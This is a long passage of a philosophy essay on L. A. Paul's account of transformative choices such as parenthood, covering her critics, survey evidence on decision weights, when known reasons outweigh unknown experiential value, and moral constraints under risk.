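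### Ways the world might be

Chang's more ambitious claim is that people facing life-changing decisions are mostly choosing between ways their lives, and the world, might go, rather than between experiences. She credits the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give its user a perfect illusion of any life. Kauppinen, in *What's So Great About Experience?*, describes a user who seems to herself to be a Nobel Prize-winning rock star and Wimbledon champion. Even someone who cared only about her own good would do better to lead that life than to hallucinate it. If so, what is good for a person depends on more than how things seem to her.

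For Chang, a couple thinking about parenthood are deciding mainly whether to bring another being into their lives, and May was deciding whether to be sighted. She also argues that events in the world can transform people. Being fired from Apple arguably transformed Steve Jobs, whatever it felt like, and sharing a sunset with his wife, responding to his children's faces and learning new skills may be what transformed May. Paul's argument, by contrast, concerns experiences that nobody can value in advance. Chang allows exceptions, such as a rollercoaster ride or a first taste of Vegemite, where people may be choosing an experience.

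Nozick's experience machine is less of a problem for Paul than it seems. She assumes that an experience has the value she is discussing only if it is real, meaning that it represents the world correctly or comes about in the right way, so she can turn the machine down too. Someone who would refuse a delightful illusion might also refuse a real life that she would hate. The thought experiment shows that feelings are not all that matters, but it leaves open how much they matter.

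Kauppinen argues that Paul is not entitled to treat real experiences as more valuable. An experience, considered purely as an experience, can be valuable only because of what it is like, and a perfect illusion is exactly like the real thing. He thinks an experience is good, broadly, because it is pleasant or contributes to happiness. Someone who follows a performance of *Macbeth* closely, but neither enjoys it nor learns from it, gets nothing out of it, however rich the experience. Mary might be delighted by her first sight of red, but would soon tire of seeing a slightly different shade every day. On his view, the machine's user has all the good experiences but lacks other things, including real achievements, relationships with actual people, autonomy and knowledge.

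### Achievement, relationships and a dying culture

The painter Gauguin, who left his family for Tahiti, is one of Kauppinen's examples of choosing for such goods. Gauguin presumably did not know what life there would be like, or whether he would succeed. But he could know that it would be better for him to become a great artist than to remain a mediocre one, and he may have had grounds for thinking that he was more likely to become one if he left. He had to judge which act would lead to which outcome, and he already knew how the outcomes ranked. (Whether he wronged his family is a separate matter.)

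Kauppinen calls such choices "story-regarding". The chooser asks whether an option would help her succeed in something worthwhile that builds on her past and fits her commitments. One couple may have a child because they see it as the next stage of their relationship, while another may stay childless because they have dedicated themselves to a cause. Someone considering marriage can ask whether her partner has stood by her at her worst and would support her work. Kauppinen considers these decisions authentic in Paul's sense, because they express what the chooser wants from life.

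In *We Can Make Rational Decisions to Have a Child*, Krishnamurthy considers reasons for becoming a parent that go beyond the chooser's own good. One of the last two members of a dying culture may believe that she ought to help it survive, and a person who feels obliged to help the destitute may adopt. Either might say that it does not matter what parenthood will be like for her. Paul allowed in an online reply that such a decision can be rational, but said that people do not usually decide this way. Krishnamurthy answers that some people do, and that an unusual way of deciding need not be irrational. She concludes that Paul has shown nothing against choices made on grounds other than what parenthood will be like. Paul limits her own claim in a way that already allows for such choices, so the two disagree mainly about how much the remaining claim matters.

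Krishnamurthy also thinks that someone who values new experiences for their own sake has a reason to have a child, much as a traveller may be glad to have tried a dish she did not enjoy. This resembles Paul's proposal to choose for the sake of discovery. Kauppinen uses invented figures to show how little such a reason contributes to the decision. Learning what parenthood is like adds 10 and never learning what lifelong childlessness is like subtracts 5, a net gain of 5. Life as a parent could be worth anything from −100 to 100, so the total for having a child runs from −95 to 105. Remaining childless brings a net loss of 5 on discovery and a life worth between 20 and 60, so its total runs from 15 to 55. Discovery shifts the comparison by only 10 points in favour of having a child, while the value of life as a parent varies by 200. Childless people make discoveries too, since nobody knows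 at thirty what it is like to be old and childless.

Kauppinen offers two reasons for thinking that a story-regarding chooser can set aside her ignorance of how an outcome will feel. One is that achievement, friendship and meaning usually outweigh happiness in major decisions. He infers this partly from how often people give up happiness for integrity, commitment or success, but he admits that the weighting is hard to prove because such goods may not be comparable on one scale. People's choices are also weak evidence, since they may be choosing badly.

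His other reason comes from psychology. People tend to overestimate how much, and for how long, events such as failing to get tenure or losing a limb will affect their happiness, an error that the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert call "impact bias". Most people return to near their usual level of happiness sooner than they expect. The known exceptions, such as caring for a severely disabled child without support, are predictably bad, so Kauppinen thinks the chooser only has to estimate how likely they are. He expects unpredictable effects on happiness to be small in the long run.

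This is useful evidence about the typical case, but Paul's chooser wants to know about herself, and an average may return to its old level even though some people never return to theirs. Kauppinen accepts that in rare cases a choice may have a large, lasting and unpredictable effect on experience, and that Paul's sceptical argument is then unanswerable. Villiger also mentions a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people forecast their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. If forecasts are poor in both cases, it is harder for Paul to maintain that transformative choices are a special problem.

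### What people say they weigh

Paul's argument includes a factual claim about how people decide. Villiger quotes Paul as writing that anyone in an affluent Western society who ignores phenomenal value rejects "a central tenet of that culture's ordinary way of thinking about the choice". In *Transformative Decisions*, Reuter and Messerli (2018) test whether phenomenal value is in fact central. They count it as central if it has at least half the total weight, because only then could it reverse the decision when every other reason points the other way.

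They illustrate this with a woman, also called Mary, who gives a weight of 0.4 to her partner's wishes, 0.35 to costs and 0.25 to what parenthood will be like. Her partner very much wants a child, which scores 1 in favour and 0 against. Costs are evenly balanced, at 0.5 each way. Leaving out what parenthood will be like, the totals are

for a child: 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575

against: 0.4 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175

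Even if parenthood would feel terrible, the case against having a child could rise only to 0.425, so Mary can choose to have one without knowing what it will be like.

To find out how much weight people give different criteria, Reuter and Messerli first asked 81 people to name the criteria they would consider most important in one of three decisions, and made a list of six from the most common answers. They then recruited new participants online to rate the six from 0 to 10. In the parenthood case, 53 people without children gave the top four criteria these average ratings.

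| Criterion | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Discussing it with a partner | 8.66 |
| External factors such as financial costs | 8.26 |
| Consistency with goals in life | 7.85 |
| Imagining what being a parent will feel like | 7.68 |

The differences between these four were not statistically significant. When Reuter and Messerli divided each person's ratings by their sum, what parenthood feels like received 17% of the weight on average, far below half. What the outcome would feel like ranked second among the criteria for becoming a vampire. It ranked first in a choice between living under alien rule on Earth and moving to an unknown planet, though not by a significant margin.

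The 17% figure is less informative than it looks, because someone who rated all six criteria equally would give each 16.7%. Someone who rated the feel of parenthood 10 would have to rate the other five 2 or less on average to give it at least half the weight, although the researchers had chosen those five because people had said they were important. Two of the five, talking to a partner and reading about the pros and cons, are ways of finding things out more than goods in their own right. A couple may spend much of their discussion on what life with a baby would be like.

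Reuter and Messerli then estimated how often people could decide without knowing what the outcome would feel like. They did not ask participants whether each criterion counted for or against having a child, so they used each participant's weights to check all 32 ways the other five criteria could point. On average, those five criteria settled the decision in about 65% of these hypothetical combinations, and the share was below half for only 6 of the 53 participants. The study did not measure how many people actually decided rationally.

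The method can also be very sensitive to small differences. In the simplest version of the model, the other five criteria have equal weights. If the feel of parenthood has a weight of 16%, each of the others has 16.8%, so even a three-to-two split between them settles the choice. If it has 17%, each of the others has 16.6%, and a three-to-two split no longer settles it. The number of combinations that settle the choice falls from 32 to 12. The 65% estimate uses people's individual weights, so it does not jump in this way, but rating scales are imprecise, and a difference of one percentage point can change the result.

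Reuter and Messerli defend their reliance on imagined decisions by pointing out that people who already had children gave similar answers about their past decisions, except that they put less weight on costs. This is somewhat reassuring, though having a child may change how parents remember their reasons. A more serious problem is that someone who thinks that what parenthood will be like matters enormously may still give it a modest rating because she has no idea how to use it in her decision. Her rating would then result from the ignorance that Paul describes.

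Other research does not supply better weights. The 2024 paper by Shahar Hechtlinger and colleagues is conceptual and offers a framework for studying transformative decisions, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How people make life's biggest decisions*. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites the paper for the approach of studying people's accounts of transformative experiences in their own words, which could reveal considerations that a fixed list of six leaves out. In *An investigation of big life decisions*, Camilleri (2023) asked 658 people to describe their ten biggest past and future decisions and rate each one on various elements. The study identifies which big decisions are most common, most important and most positively evaluated, but does not address how much the feel of an outcome should count.

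No survey could answer that last question by itself. If most people gave little weight to what parenthood will be like, Paul would be wrong about her culture, and her argument would apply to fewer decisions. But a person who did care about it would have no reason to stop just because she was in a minority. A survey in Paul's favour would not undermine Chang's view that anyone who treats parenthood simply as a way to get the best experience has misunderstood the choice. Surveys can show whose decisions Paul's argument applies to, and Reuter and Messerli claim little more than this when they say they are testing its descriptive part.

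### Why the feel of a life may still matter

Paul does not need to claim that only experience matters. In a reply to her critics, Paul (2019) says that for most of us it matters what our futures will be like and whether we will be happy. A doctor offered a post at a hospital in a distant country might know how many patients she would treat and how well the work fits her career. It would still be quite reasonable for her to ask what living there would be like, and she would not be treating her life as a session in Nozick's experience machine. Kauppinen and Chang both accept that the answer would be one relevant consideration.

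Once the unknown value is relevant, its possible size matters, and Villiger has defended Paul's view that it could always outweigh the goods a person can assess. He adds that a personal transformation may make some of those other goods hard to assess as well. This is a particular problem for story-regarding choice, in which a person considers whether an option fits their existing commitments. A woman who stays childless to do research can judge that decision by her commitment to research. If she has a child, she may come to care less about research, and a choice that broke with her old commitments may fit her new ones very well. Kauppinen could reply that an achievement is good for her whether or not she still cares about it, but it would be odd to say that it is the achievement that best fits the life she then has.

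## When known reasons are enough to settle the choice

Objective goods can settle a choice only if they are large enough compared with what the chooser does not know, and Paul accepts that sometimes they are. A footnote to her 2015 article says that her argument would still hold if it included the effects of a birth on the environment and the population, unless their value is supposed to "swamp" the phenomenal value. But phenomenal value could also swamp the known reasons. Paul points out that if a woman wants a child to pass on some of her DNA, a bad enough life as a parent would outweigh the value of satisfying that wish.

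A cash reward can be reason enough to taste Vegemite because the stakes are low. But Paul says her critics would have to show that the other, known outcomes of having a first child matter enough to outweigh what parenthood is like, and she thinks the reverse is much more likely.

### How large the known advantage must be

Take a woman choosing between having a child and remaining childless. Let *D* be the advantage that the reasons she knows about give to having a child. Let *x* be the unknown phenomenal difference, meaning how much better life as a parent would be to live through than life without children. If it would be worse, *x* is negative. She does not know *x*, but suppose she has grounds for thinking that it lies somewhere between −*b* and +*b*. The total advantage of having a child is *D* + *x*, which cannot be lower than *D* − *b* or higher than *D* + *b*. So having a child is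 better even in the worst case if

*D* > *b*

Known reasons that meet this condition swamp the phenomenal value, so the woman does not have to find out what *x* is or how probable its different values are. Three cases on the same scale show when the condition holds.

| Known advantage *D* | Limit *b* on the unknown difference | Total advantage | Do the known reasons settle the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
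| 30 | 20 | 10 to 50 | Yes |
| 30 | 50 | −20 to 80 | No |
| −40 to 70 | 0 | −40 to 70 | No |

If the limit is 20, the woman will be at least 10 better off with a child, even though she still doesn't know what parenthood is like. If her known reasons are the same but the limit is 50, she could be anywhere from 20 worse off to 80 better off.

The bottom row of the table fits a man who emigrates only to support his parents and does not care what life abroad will be like for him. If he finds steady work, his family will be 70 better off, and if he doesn't, the cost of the journey will leave them 40 worse off. His qualia-ignorance no longer matters, but he still has which-ignorance. When *D* is a range, its lowest value must be greater than *b* to settle the choice, and here it is negative. An AI handover judged only by its effects would raise the same problem, since nobody has observed those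 effects. The emigrant can at least look for probabilities in wage records and in the histories of people who left before him. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected value of going is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × (−40) = 15.

Reuter and Messerli use the same condition, except that they also count a known advantage equal to the limit as enough. In their example of a woman deciding whether to have a child, the known advantage is 0.4 and the limit is 0.25, the weight she gives to what parenthood will be like.

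The range does not have to be symmetrical. Someone whose known reasons favour having a child only needs a limit on how bad parenthood could be, because an unexpectedly wonderful life as a parent would make her choice even better. If *x* could be anything from −20 to 1,000, a known advantage of 30 would be enough. If her known reasons favoured remaining childless, she would instead need a limit on how good parenthood could be.

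### Outweighing, trumping and dominating

In her 2014 book, Paul describes her cases as choices where no external reason "trumps or dominates" and makes it unnecessary to think about what the outcome will be like. Chang replies that known reasons can be decisive without trumping or dominating the choice.

One consideration trumps another if it takes priority whatever the amounts involved. If objective goods trumped phenomenal value, a known advantage of 1 in objective goods would take priority over an unknown difference of 1,000 in phenomenal value, and nobody would need to estimate *b*. Some people think that rights and duties are never weighed against good results. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Dominance is little help to a prospective parent who cares what parenthood will be like, because she would have to know that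 parenthood is no worse than childlessness in that respect too.

Outweighing is more familiar than trumping. A higher salary can outweigh a longer commute, but a long enough commute would outweigh the salary. Chang claims only that the objective goods Mike May expected from sight outweigh the unknown value of the experience. This is easier to accept than a claim that they trump it, which would imply that a tiny gain in independence justifies any amount of misery. But whether one value outweighs another depends on the amounts, so she needs a limit on the unknown value.

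The distinction also clarifies the exchange about the last members of a dying culture. *A last thought on Paul* (2013), a blog post, claims that a duty to save the culture can outweigh any phenomenal value that a person associates with having a child. But Paul's concession applied only "if you're really not basing your decision at all" on what being a parent will be like. For such a person, *b* is zero. Someone who does care what parenthood will be like, but considers the duty more important, must either find a limit on the unknown value or claim that the duty trumps it.

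### When the ranges overlap

Chang sees no special difficulty in options that have only a rough value, because decision theorists can represent a rough value as a range of numbers. If one option is worth between 40 and 60 and another between 20 and 35, the first is better. If the second is instead worth between 30 and 50, the ranges overlap, and the first could be anywhere from 30 better to 10 worse. Chang notes that economists and decision theorists disagree about what is rational in such cases, and she leaves the question open.

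Different rules can favor different choices for the woman who would be anywhere from 20 worse off to 80 better off with a child. If her childless life counts as zero, she should remain childless under maximin, since the worst that can happen with a child is −20, but have a child under maximax, since the best that can happen is 80. Paul rejected both rules for unfamiliar experiences because they require values for the outcomes, but this woman can apply them because she has a limit on those values. A limit can therefore be useful even when it is too wide for swamping.

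Chang suggests that people may treat such options as roughly equally good, or "on a par". On her account, two things are on a par when they can be compared but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. A person can reasonably choose either of two such options. But this woman's ranges overlap because she lacks information. One of her options may be far better than the other, and she cannot tell which. Treating them as on a par might excuse her choice, but it would not reduce the difference between them.

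We can know that one option is better than another even when the ranges of their possible values overlap. Suppose that May had to choose between two surgeons offering the same operation, and that sight was worth between 40 and 60 to him whoever restored it. One surgeon charges less, and the saving is worth 5, so going to her is worth between 45 and 65. The ranges overlap from 45 to 60, but she is the better choice whatever seeing turns out to be like, because both options include the same unknown value. The choice depends on the range of the difference between the options, and here the difference is exactly 5.

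### Who may set the limit

Chang's comparisons with terrible things do set a lower limit on *x*, though usually a very loose one. One is that having a child will be better than being slowly dismembered without anaesthetic. If dismemberment is worth −10,000 on a scale where the known reasons for having a child add up to 30, the woman has learned only that *x* is above −10,000, but she needs to know that it is above −30. Someone whose known reasons favour childlessness learns nothing useful, because she needs to know how good parenthood could be.

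A critic of Paul could look for closer comparisons. A prospective parent might be confident that having a child will be better than twenty years in prison, fairly confident that it will be better than twenty years in a job she hates, and unsure whether it will be better than twenty years in a dull job. Each comparison narrows the range, but each needs more evidence than the one before. She may well have no confidence in the comparison that would bring the limit below *D*.

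Paul denies that prospective parents can "rationally restrict the range of utilities and their probabilities in any reasonable way". A defender of this claim can appeal to her point about intensity. If seeing red gave Mary a fear unlike any she had felt, she could not have known from her earlier fears how bad it could get.

This defence goes too far if it means that nobody can ever know limits on how good or bad an unfamiliar experience will be. The tourist who accepts money to taste Vegemite must have reason to think that the taste won't be bad enough to outweigh the money. She has never tasted it, so her reason presumably comes from other people, many of whom have eaten it and suffered little worse than disgust. Paul thinks that the tourist's choice can be rational, so she should accept that testimony can establish such limits. She also grants that you could use decision theory if a perfect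 physical duplicate of you had a child and then told you what values to assign, though she dismisses the case as science fiction.

Paul's view is easier to defend if it claims only that the evidence about parenthood is too poor to yield a useful limit. She imagines sorting people into classes, such as Lucky Parents, who are better off than they would have been without children, and Unlucky Parents, who are worse off. She reports that the studies available to her were mixed, that many found lower life satisfaction among parents with children at home, and that research on which kinds of people do well as parents was at an early stage. Better data of this sort would still not be enough for swamping, because a limit depends on how much people lose by having a child, and the sizes of the classes show only how many people lose. If 95% of parents were lucky and the rest were ruined, the limit would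 have to allow for ruin.

The chooser herself has a better claim to decide how much feelings should count against other goods. Suppose she counts them at a quarter of their size. If the two lives could differ in how they feel by as much as 80, *b* is 20, and a known advantage of 30 is enough. If they could differ by as much as 200, *b* is 50, and the same advantage is not enough. The weight may be hers to decide, but that does not settle whether the largest possible difference is 80 or 200.

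Reuter and Messerli avoid this problem by scoring every criterion between 0 and 1, so an unknown feeling can change the total by no more than its weight. If parenthood could feel twice as bad as their scale allows, the limit in their example would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, more than the known advantage of 0.4.

*Evaluating Transformative Decisions* (Chituc, Paul and Crockett, 2021) repeated the survey and found evidence that people gave little weight to what parenthood is like because they could not evaluate it, an effect psychologists call evaluability bias. A person who calculates *b* from the weight she reports may therefore get too small a value and wrongly conclude that her known reasons settle the choice.

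### Averaging over the unknown

Someone who cannot show that *D* is greater than *b* may be tempted to reason from her ignorance. She has no idea whether parenthood will feel better or worse than childlessness, so she treats the two possibilities as equally likely and equally large. The average of *x* is then zero, and the expected advantage of having a child is just *D*. By this reasoning, she should have the child if the known advantage is 30 and the limit is 50. Any other known advantage would also be enough, however large the unknown value might be.

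The argument begs the question against Paul, because an average requires probabilities for the different values of *x*, and Paul denies that a prospective parent can rationally assign them. Having no idea whether something will be good or bad is different from having evidence that the chances are even. Suppose there is really an 85% chance that *x* is −50 and a 15% chance that it is 50. The average is then −35, and the expected advantage of having a child is 30 − 35 = −5. Paul calls it an "unacceptable mistake" to assign a value that one cannot know, and zero is an assigned value too.

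Chang also multiplies probabilities by values when she treats May's operation as a gamble, but she argues separately that other people's experience can supply the figures. If that argument succeeds, a prospective parent can estimate the phenomenal value in the usual way and does not need swamping. Swamping is useful to someone who grants Paul, at least for the sake of argument, that no such estimate is possible, and that person cannot consistently average over the unknown value.

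A person may need only a little evidence. If *x* is either −50 or 50 and *D* is 30, having a child has the higher expected value unless the chance of the bad result is 80% or more. She could choose rationally without a precise probability if she had good reason to think most people like her did not find parenthood that bad.

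## Rights, duties and the interests of other people

Known reasons can outweigh an unknown value only if the chooser has some idea how large the unknown value could be. Moral reasons sometimes seem to be an exception. If a new life would involve murdering people, a person can turn it down without estimating how enjoyable it would be.

### Forbidding, requiring and adding weight

Suppose the vampires in Paul's story could live only by killing innocent people. A moral constraint is a right or duty that rules out an act even if the act would have good results, and the constraint against killing innocent people would forbid becoming a vampire. Nothing a person could learn about what immortality is like would make the killing permissible. But ruling out one option settles a choice only if a single option remains. If she could also become a werewolf, and werewolves harmed no one, she would still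 have to choose between an unknown life and the one she has.

A moral reason can also require one option and so rule out all the others. *Choosing to be changed*, a paper on Paul's proposal to choose for the sake of discovery, cites the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes's example of a queen whose throne needs an heir. If the queen has a duty to provide one, she can decide to have a child without asking what motherhood will be like.

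More often, a moral reason only adds weight to one side. The would-be vampire's mother would grieve for her, and a doctor with centuries to live might cure a great many people. These reasons don't settle the choice unless they are strong enough compared with the unknown value of being a vampire. The same fact can also count differently under different moral theories. A man who has promised to look after his parents may think that the promise forbids him to emigrate, or that a good enough life abroad would outweigh it.

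Paul's 2014 book excludes choices that an external reason trumps, so a vampire who must kill to eat is not a counterexample to it. Her own would-be vampire could drink chicken blood instead. Paul and her moral critics therefore disagree partly about how common trumping reasons are. *Choosing to be changed* holds that many, perhaps most, transformative choices are ethical. That is probably true, but an ethical choice need not include a trumping reason. For example, nearly every decision to have a child affects a partner, yet few couples have a duty either to have a child or not to. In most such choices the moral reasons carry weight but don't settle the matter, so Paul's problem remains for anyone who also cares what the new life will be like.

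### Choosing a life in order to find out

*Choosing to be changed* argues that Paul has found a genuine problem but that her solution is incomplete and can be morally objectionable. In one example, Julia, a doctor from a small English town, is deciding whether to work in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. On Paul's proposal, Julia can go if she values finding out what the work is like and how it will change her. The paper says she already has a better reason: she is a doctor and cares about helping people in need. Similarly, a man who misses a football match to comfort a friend whose mother has died goes because he wants to be a good friend, not because he has compared how the two evenings would feel.

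This is close to Kauppinen's story-regarding choice, and it faces the same objection, that going to Syria may change what Julia cares about. The author answers that a person who cares little about how an outcome will feel need not consult values she may later acquire, because she wants her decision to express the values she has now. That answer is convincing for Julia, who would be helping patients whether or not she later regretted going, but less so for someone whose changed values would make her worse at what she had set out to do.

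The moral objection concerns the reasons people can give to those affected by their choices. Suppose someone asks an expectant mother why she became pregnant, and she replies that she wanted to find out what being a parent would be like. The author thinks this answer should not satisfy us. We would expect her to say that she wanted to love and care for a child, or that she thought she would be a good parent. A husband who asked his wife why she married him would be no happier with "to find out what it would be like".

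Most husbands would be hurt by that answer, but that doesn't make the marriage wrong. Someone who marries out of curiosity and then keeps all her vows has violated nobody's rights. The objection is to her motive, and it doesn't help her decide whether to marry. Expecting to be a good parent is one of the more acceptable reasons for having a child, but it also depends on something a woman cannot easily know, which is how parenthood will change her. The author says that her reasons for having a child would remain acceptable even if severe postnatal depression made her a poor mother. This seems right about blame, but whether her prediction was correct matters a great deal to the child.

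The author also separates two versions of Paul's view. On the strong version, discovery is the only rational ground for choosing a transformative experience. On the weak version, it is the only rational ground based on what the experience will be like, and people may have other grounds. Paul holds the weak version, so the moral objection applies to her only to the extent that she overemphasizes discovery. The author allows that discovery is an appropriate ground for someone who wants to enlist purely to learn what battle is like. It could also break the tie for someone whose values support having a child and remaining childless equally.

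### Taking a moral judgement on trust

A person who is unsure of her moral reasons could ask other people about them too. Chang cites Elizabeth Harman's 2015 article *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* for the claim that a childless person can get reliable evidence from parents who resemble her, including in their moral and social circumstances.

Moral testimony is someone's word that an act is right or wrong, or that a way of life is worth living. Relying on it can seem stranger than relying on testimony about facts. We readily trust a friend about train times, but an adult who thinks eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so seems not to understand why it might be wrong. A prospective parent may need both kinds of testimony. When a mother says the sleepless years were worth it, she is reporting how they felt and also judging what matters in a life.

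Transformation makes moral testimony harder to use. Chang notes that people may come to see an experience differently after having it, and that a listener should allow for this. If a would-be vampire asked vampires whether it is wrong to drink human blood, they might sincerely say that it isn't. She would have the same reason to discount this answer as to discount their enthusiasm for being vampires, since the bite may have caused both. Parents who say that they now understand what they owe a child seem much more trustworthy. But she can tell the two cases apart only by relying on some moral beliefs of her own.

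### An act that might violate a right

Suppose now that the would-be vampire is no longer certain to kill, and would probably live on chicken blood, with a small chance of killing someone. A person who believes in absolute constraints, which no amount of good can override, has to say how much risk of breaking one is acceptable. Some risk must be, because even driving a friend to the airport, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, carries some risk of killing a pedestrian. A constraint also cannot apply only to people who are certain they would break it, because almost nobody is ever certain. The natural compromise is a limit, such as 5%, below which the risk is acceptable. One objection is that 5% seems no more justified than 4% or 6%.

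Frank Jackson, who invented the Mary thought experiment, and Michael Smith raise another objection in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). They imagine two people skiing down a mountain by different paths. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier. Under your moral theory, you should shoot a skier who is trying to kill, but you are absolutely forbidden to shoot one who is merely oblivious. You cannot tell whether either skier is trying to kill.

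Suppose that each skier has a 3% chance of being innocent, independently of the other, and that the limit is 5%. Each shot is then permissible. The chance that at least one of the two skiers is innocent is

1 − (1 − 0.03)² = 1 − 0.9409 = 0.0591

or about 5.9%. You may shoot one skier and you may shoot the other, but it seems that you may not shoot both. With a 5% limit, the same thing happens whenever each skier's chance of being innocent is between about 2.5% and 5%.

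A defender of the limit could say that it applies to each shot separately. It would then permit you to kill the two skiers with two bullets. But if you were a good enough marksman to kill both with one bullet, the limit would forbid that shot, because it is a single act with a 5.9% risk.

Transformative choices are especially prone to this problem because one decision can commit a person to a long series of later acts. Suppose a vampire feeds every night and has a 0.1% chance of killing someone each time. The risk on each night, considered separately, is far below the limit, but if she considers the decision to become a vampire as a whole, the risk passes 5% after 52 nights and reaches about 31% after a year. Institutions face the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any sufficiently large criminal justice system is all but certain to convict an innocent person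 at some point.

In response, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, propose applying the limit separately to each person who might be wronged. This removes the puzzle about bullets, because each skier faces a 3% risk of wrongful death however many bullets you use. However, Jackson and Smith (2016), in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology*, answer that the puzzle returns when several acts might wrong the same person. Another objection is that the proposal would allow someone to expose 100 people to a 4% risk of death each, but not one person to a 6% risk. If the risks are independent, four of the hundred will die on average, and there is about a 98% chance that at least one will. Someone who imposed such risks on one person at a time, and never on the same person twice, could also stay within the limit and almost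 certainly kill somebody eventually.

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney defends judging each choice separately. (Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have better results.) He argues that a marksman who could have spared either skier makes two choices, even if he carries them out with one bullet, so he may shoot both. But if the only available shot would hit both skiers, the marksman has just one choice, and the combined risk counts. This means the marksman may kill both with one bullet only if he could also have shot them separately, which Tarsney admits is very counterintuitive.

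Tarsney also answers the complaint that any limit is arbitrary. In his example, a man with tickets to a big game thinks he may have promised a friend to help paint her house that afternoon, and he cannot reach her to ask. The game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. The man is an absolutist, so he ranks keeping a promise above any amount of enjoyment and breaking one below any amount of misery. Tarsney compares the options by stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level.

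If the chance that he made the promise is 50%, painting stochastically dominates the game. Painting is worth at least 20 if he promised, and the game is worth at least 20 if he didn't, so each has a 50% chance of being worth that much. But painting is certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only a 50% chance of that. If the chance that he promised is 49%, neither option dominates, because the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20, compared with 49% for painting, while painting is still certain to be worth at least 5.

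This result would be the same if the game were worth 20,000. So when the chance of breaking an absolute duty is 50% or more, the chooser can ignore how good the risky option might feel, which is what a moral critic of Paul would want. Below 50%, how good it might feel can matter. Tarsney supposes that there is a one-in-three chance that the man's team will lose and that he would then value the afternoon at −10. Painting then dominates if the chance that he promised is at least 40%. In general, painting dominates if that chance is at least *w*/(1 + *w*), where *w* is the chance that the game would be more enjoyable than painting. Someone considering an unfamiliar life may be unable to estimate *w*, in which case she knows only that the threshold is no higher than 50%.

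A 50% limit is too high for serious wrongs. Tarsney agrees that a judge should not ignore a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person. He presents the limit as the minimum caution a deontologist must accept, and allows for stricter principles.

Another reply is to give violations of the constraint a very large negative value. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the value of saving lives can never exceed 100 in total, and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. No number of lives saved could then justify a killing that was certain to be wrongful, but a risk of up to 10% could be acceptable if enough lives were at stake. Suppose that saving ten people is worth 50 and saving twenty is worth 90. A 3% risk of killing an innocent skier subtracts 30, so shooting one skier has an expected value of 50 − 30 = 20, and shooting both has an expected value of 90 − 60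 = 30. The value of shooting both is the same whether you use one bullet or two.

Here a constraint only adds weight, though a great deal of it. Someone considering an unfamiliar life would have to include its unknown value in the same sum, and the weight against violating a right would be decisive only if that value had a limit. Tarsney thinks this approach gives up most of what made deontology distinctive. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, also defends constraints against the charge that they cannot handle risk, partly by distinguishing types of theory that earlier writers had conflated.

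Rights therefore help more with qualia-ignorance than with which-ignorance. The would-be vampire doesn't need to know what blood will taste like to her to know that she must not kill for it. But she does need to know how likely she is to kill, which depends partly on what she will want after the change. She may resolve now to drink only from chickens and later stop caring about that resolution.

Her ignorance may also give her a duty to find out more. Swenson notes in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information* that people often have a duty to look for evidence before making a morally significant choice. The person deciding whether to become a vampire could ask how many vampires who began with chickens have stayed with them. The answer might be all she needs to apply a limit, though she would learn nothing from it about what being a vampire is like.

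### What is good for other people

Respecting people's rights requires less knowledge of what their experiences will be like than doing what is best for them does. Killing a man violates his right to life whether or not he would have enjoyed the years he lost. Helping someone requires some idea of what would be good for him, and if the help would change his life in a way he has never experienced, he may not know what would be good for him either.

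One of Paul's own examples is parents deciding whether their deaf child should have a cochlear implant, a device that gives some deaf people a sense of sound. *Choosing to be changed* reports Shupe's objection that Paul's solution has the parents ask how much they themselves value discovery, when what matters most is what the implant will be like for the child. The objection seems correct, but it leaves the parents with a harder question, because they cannot have the child's experience and the child is usually too young to have an informed opinion about it.

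The parents might hope that the child will thank them later. In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) examines this kind of justification, which she calls "you'll be glad I did it" reasoning, and argues that it has limits. One reason for caution is that the parents may expect gratitude whatever they decide, in which case that expectation cannot help them choose. A child who grows up with an implant may be glad to have it, but the same child without one might have grown up among deaf people and been glad of that.

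In *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, Sebo and Paul discuss effective altruists, who use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible for everyone. Effective altruists try hard not to favour their own feelings, and they care whether a job suits them mainly because it affects how much good they do. Sebo and Paul imagine one who is choosing between graduate school, law school and a career in finance. In finance she could earn millions and give most of it away, but she might also lose her commitment to giving, or come to think she needs to spend more on herself to do good.

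Suppose a career in finance would do 100 units of good if she stayed committed and none if she didn't, while a career in law would certainly do 30. Finance has the higher expected value if she is more than 30% likely to stay committed. Even if she left her own happiness out of the calculation, she would still need to predict how the job would change her.

Sebo and Paul doubt that she can estimate the percentage from the available evidence. When they wrote, the movement was too young for long-term studies of people who had taken such jobs, and she might not resemble the people in those studies anyway. She could look at how earlier changes of role had affected her, but finance might affect her differently. She could also try a summer internship, but Sebo and Paul object that it might not teach her enough unless it also began to change her preferences. That seems too pessimistic, because an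 intern can learn how her colleagues spend their money and whether she is good at the work before her own preferences change.

They also call the altruist's problem ignorance rather than mere uncertainty, for the reason Paul gives about parenthood, but that reason has less force for someone impartial. Her own experience is only one person's, and she could help many, so failing to imagine life as a banker leaves only a small part of the total unknown. Her larger problem is not knowing what she will do with the money, a case of which-ignorance.

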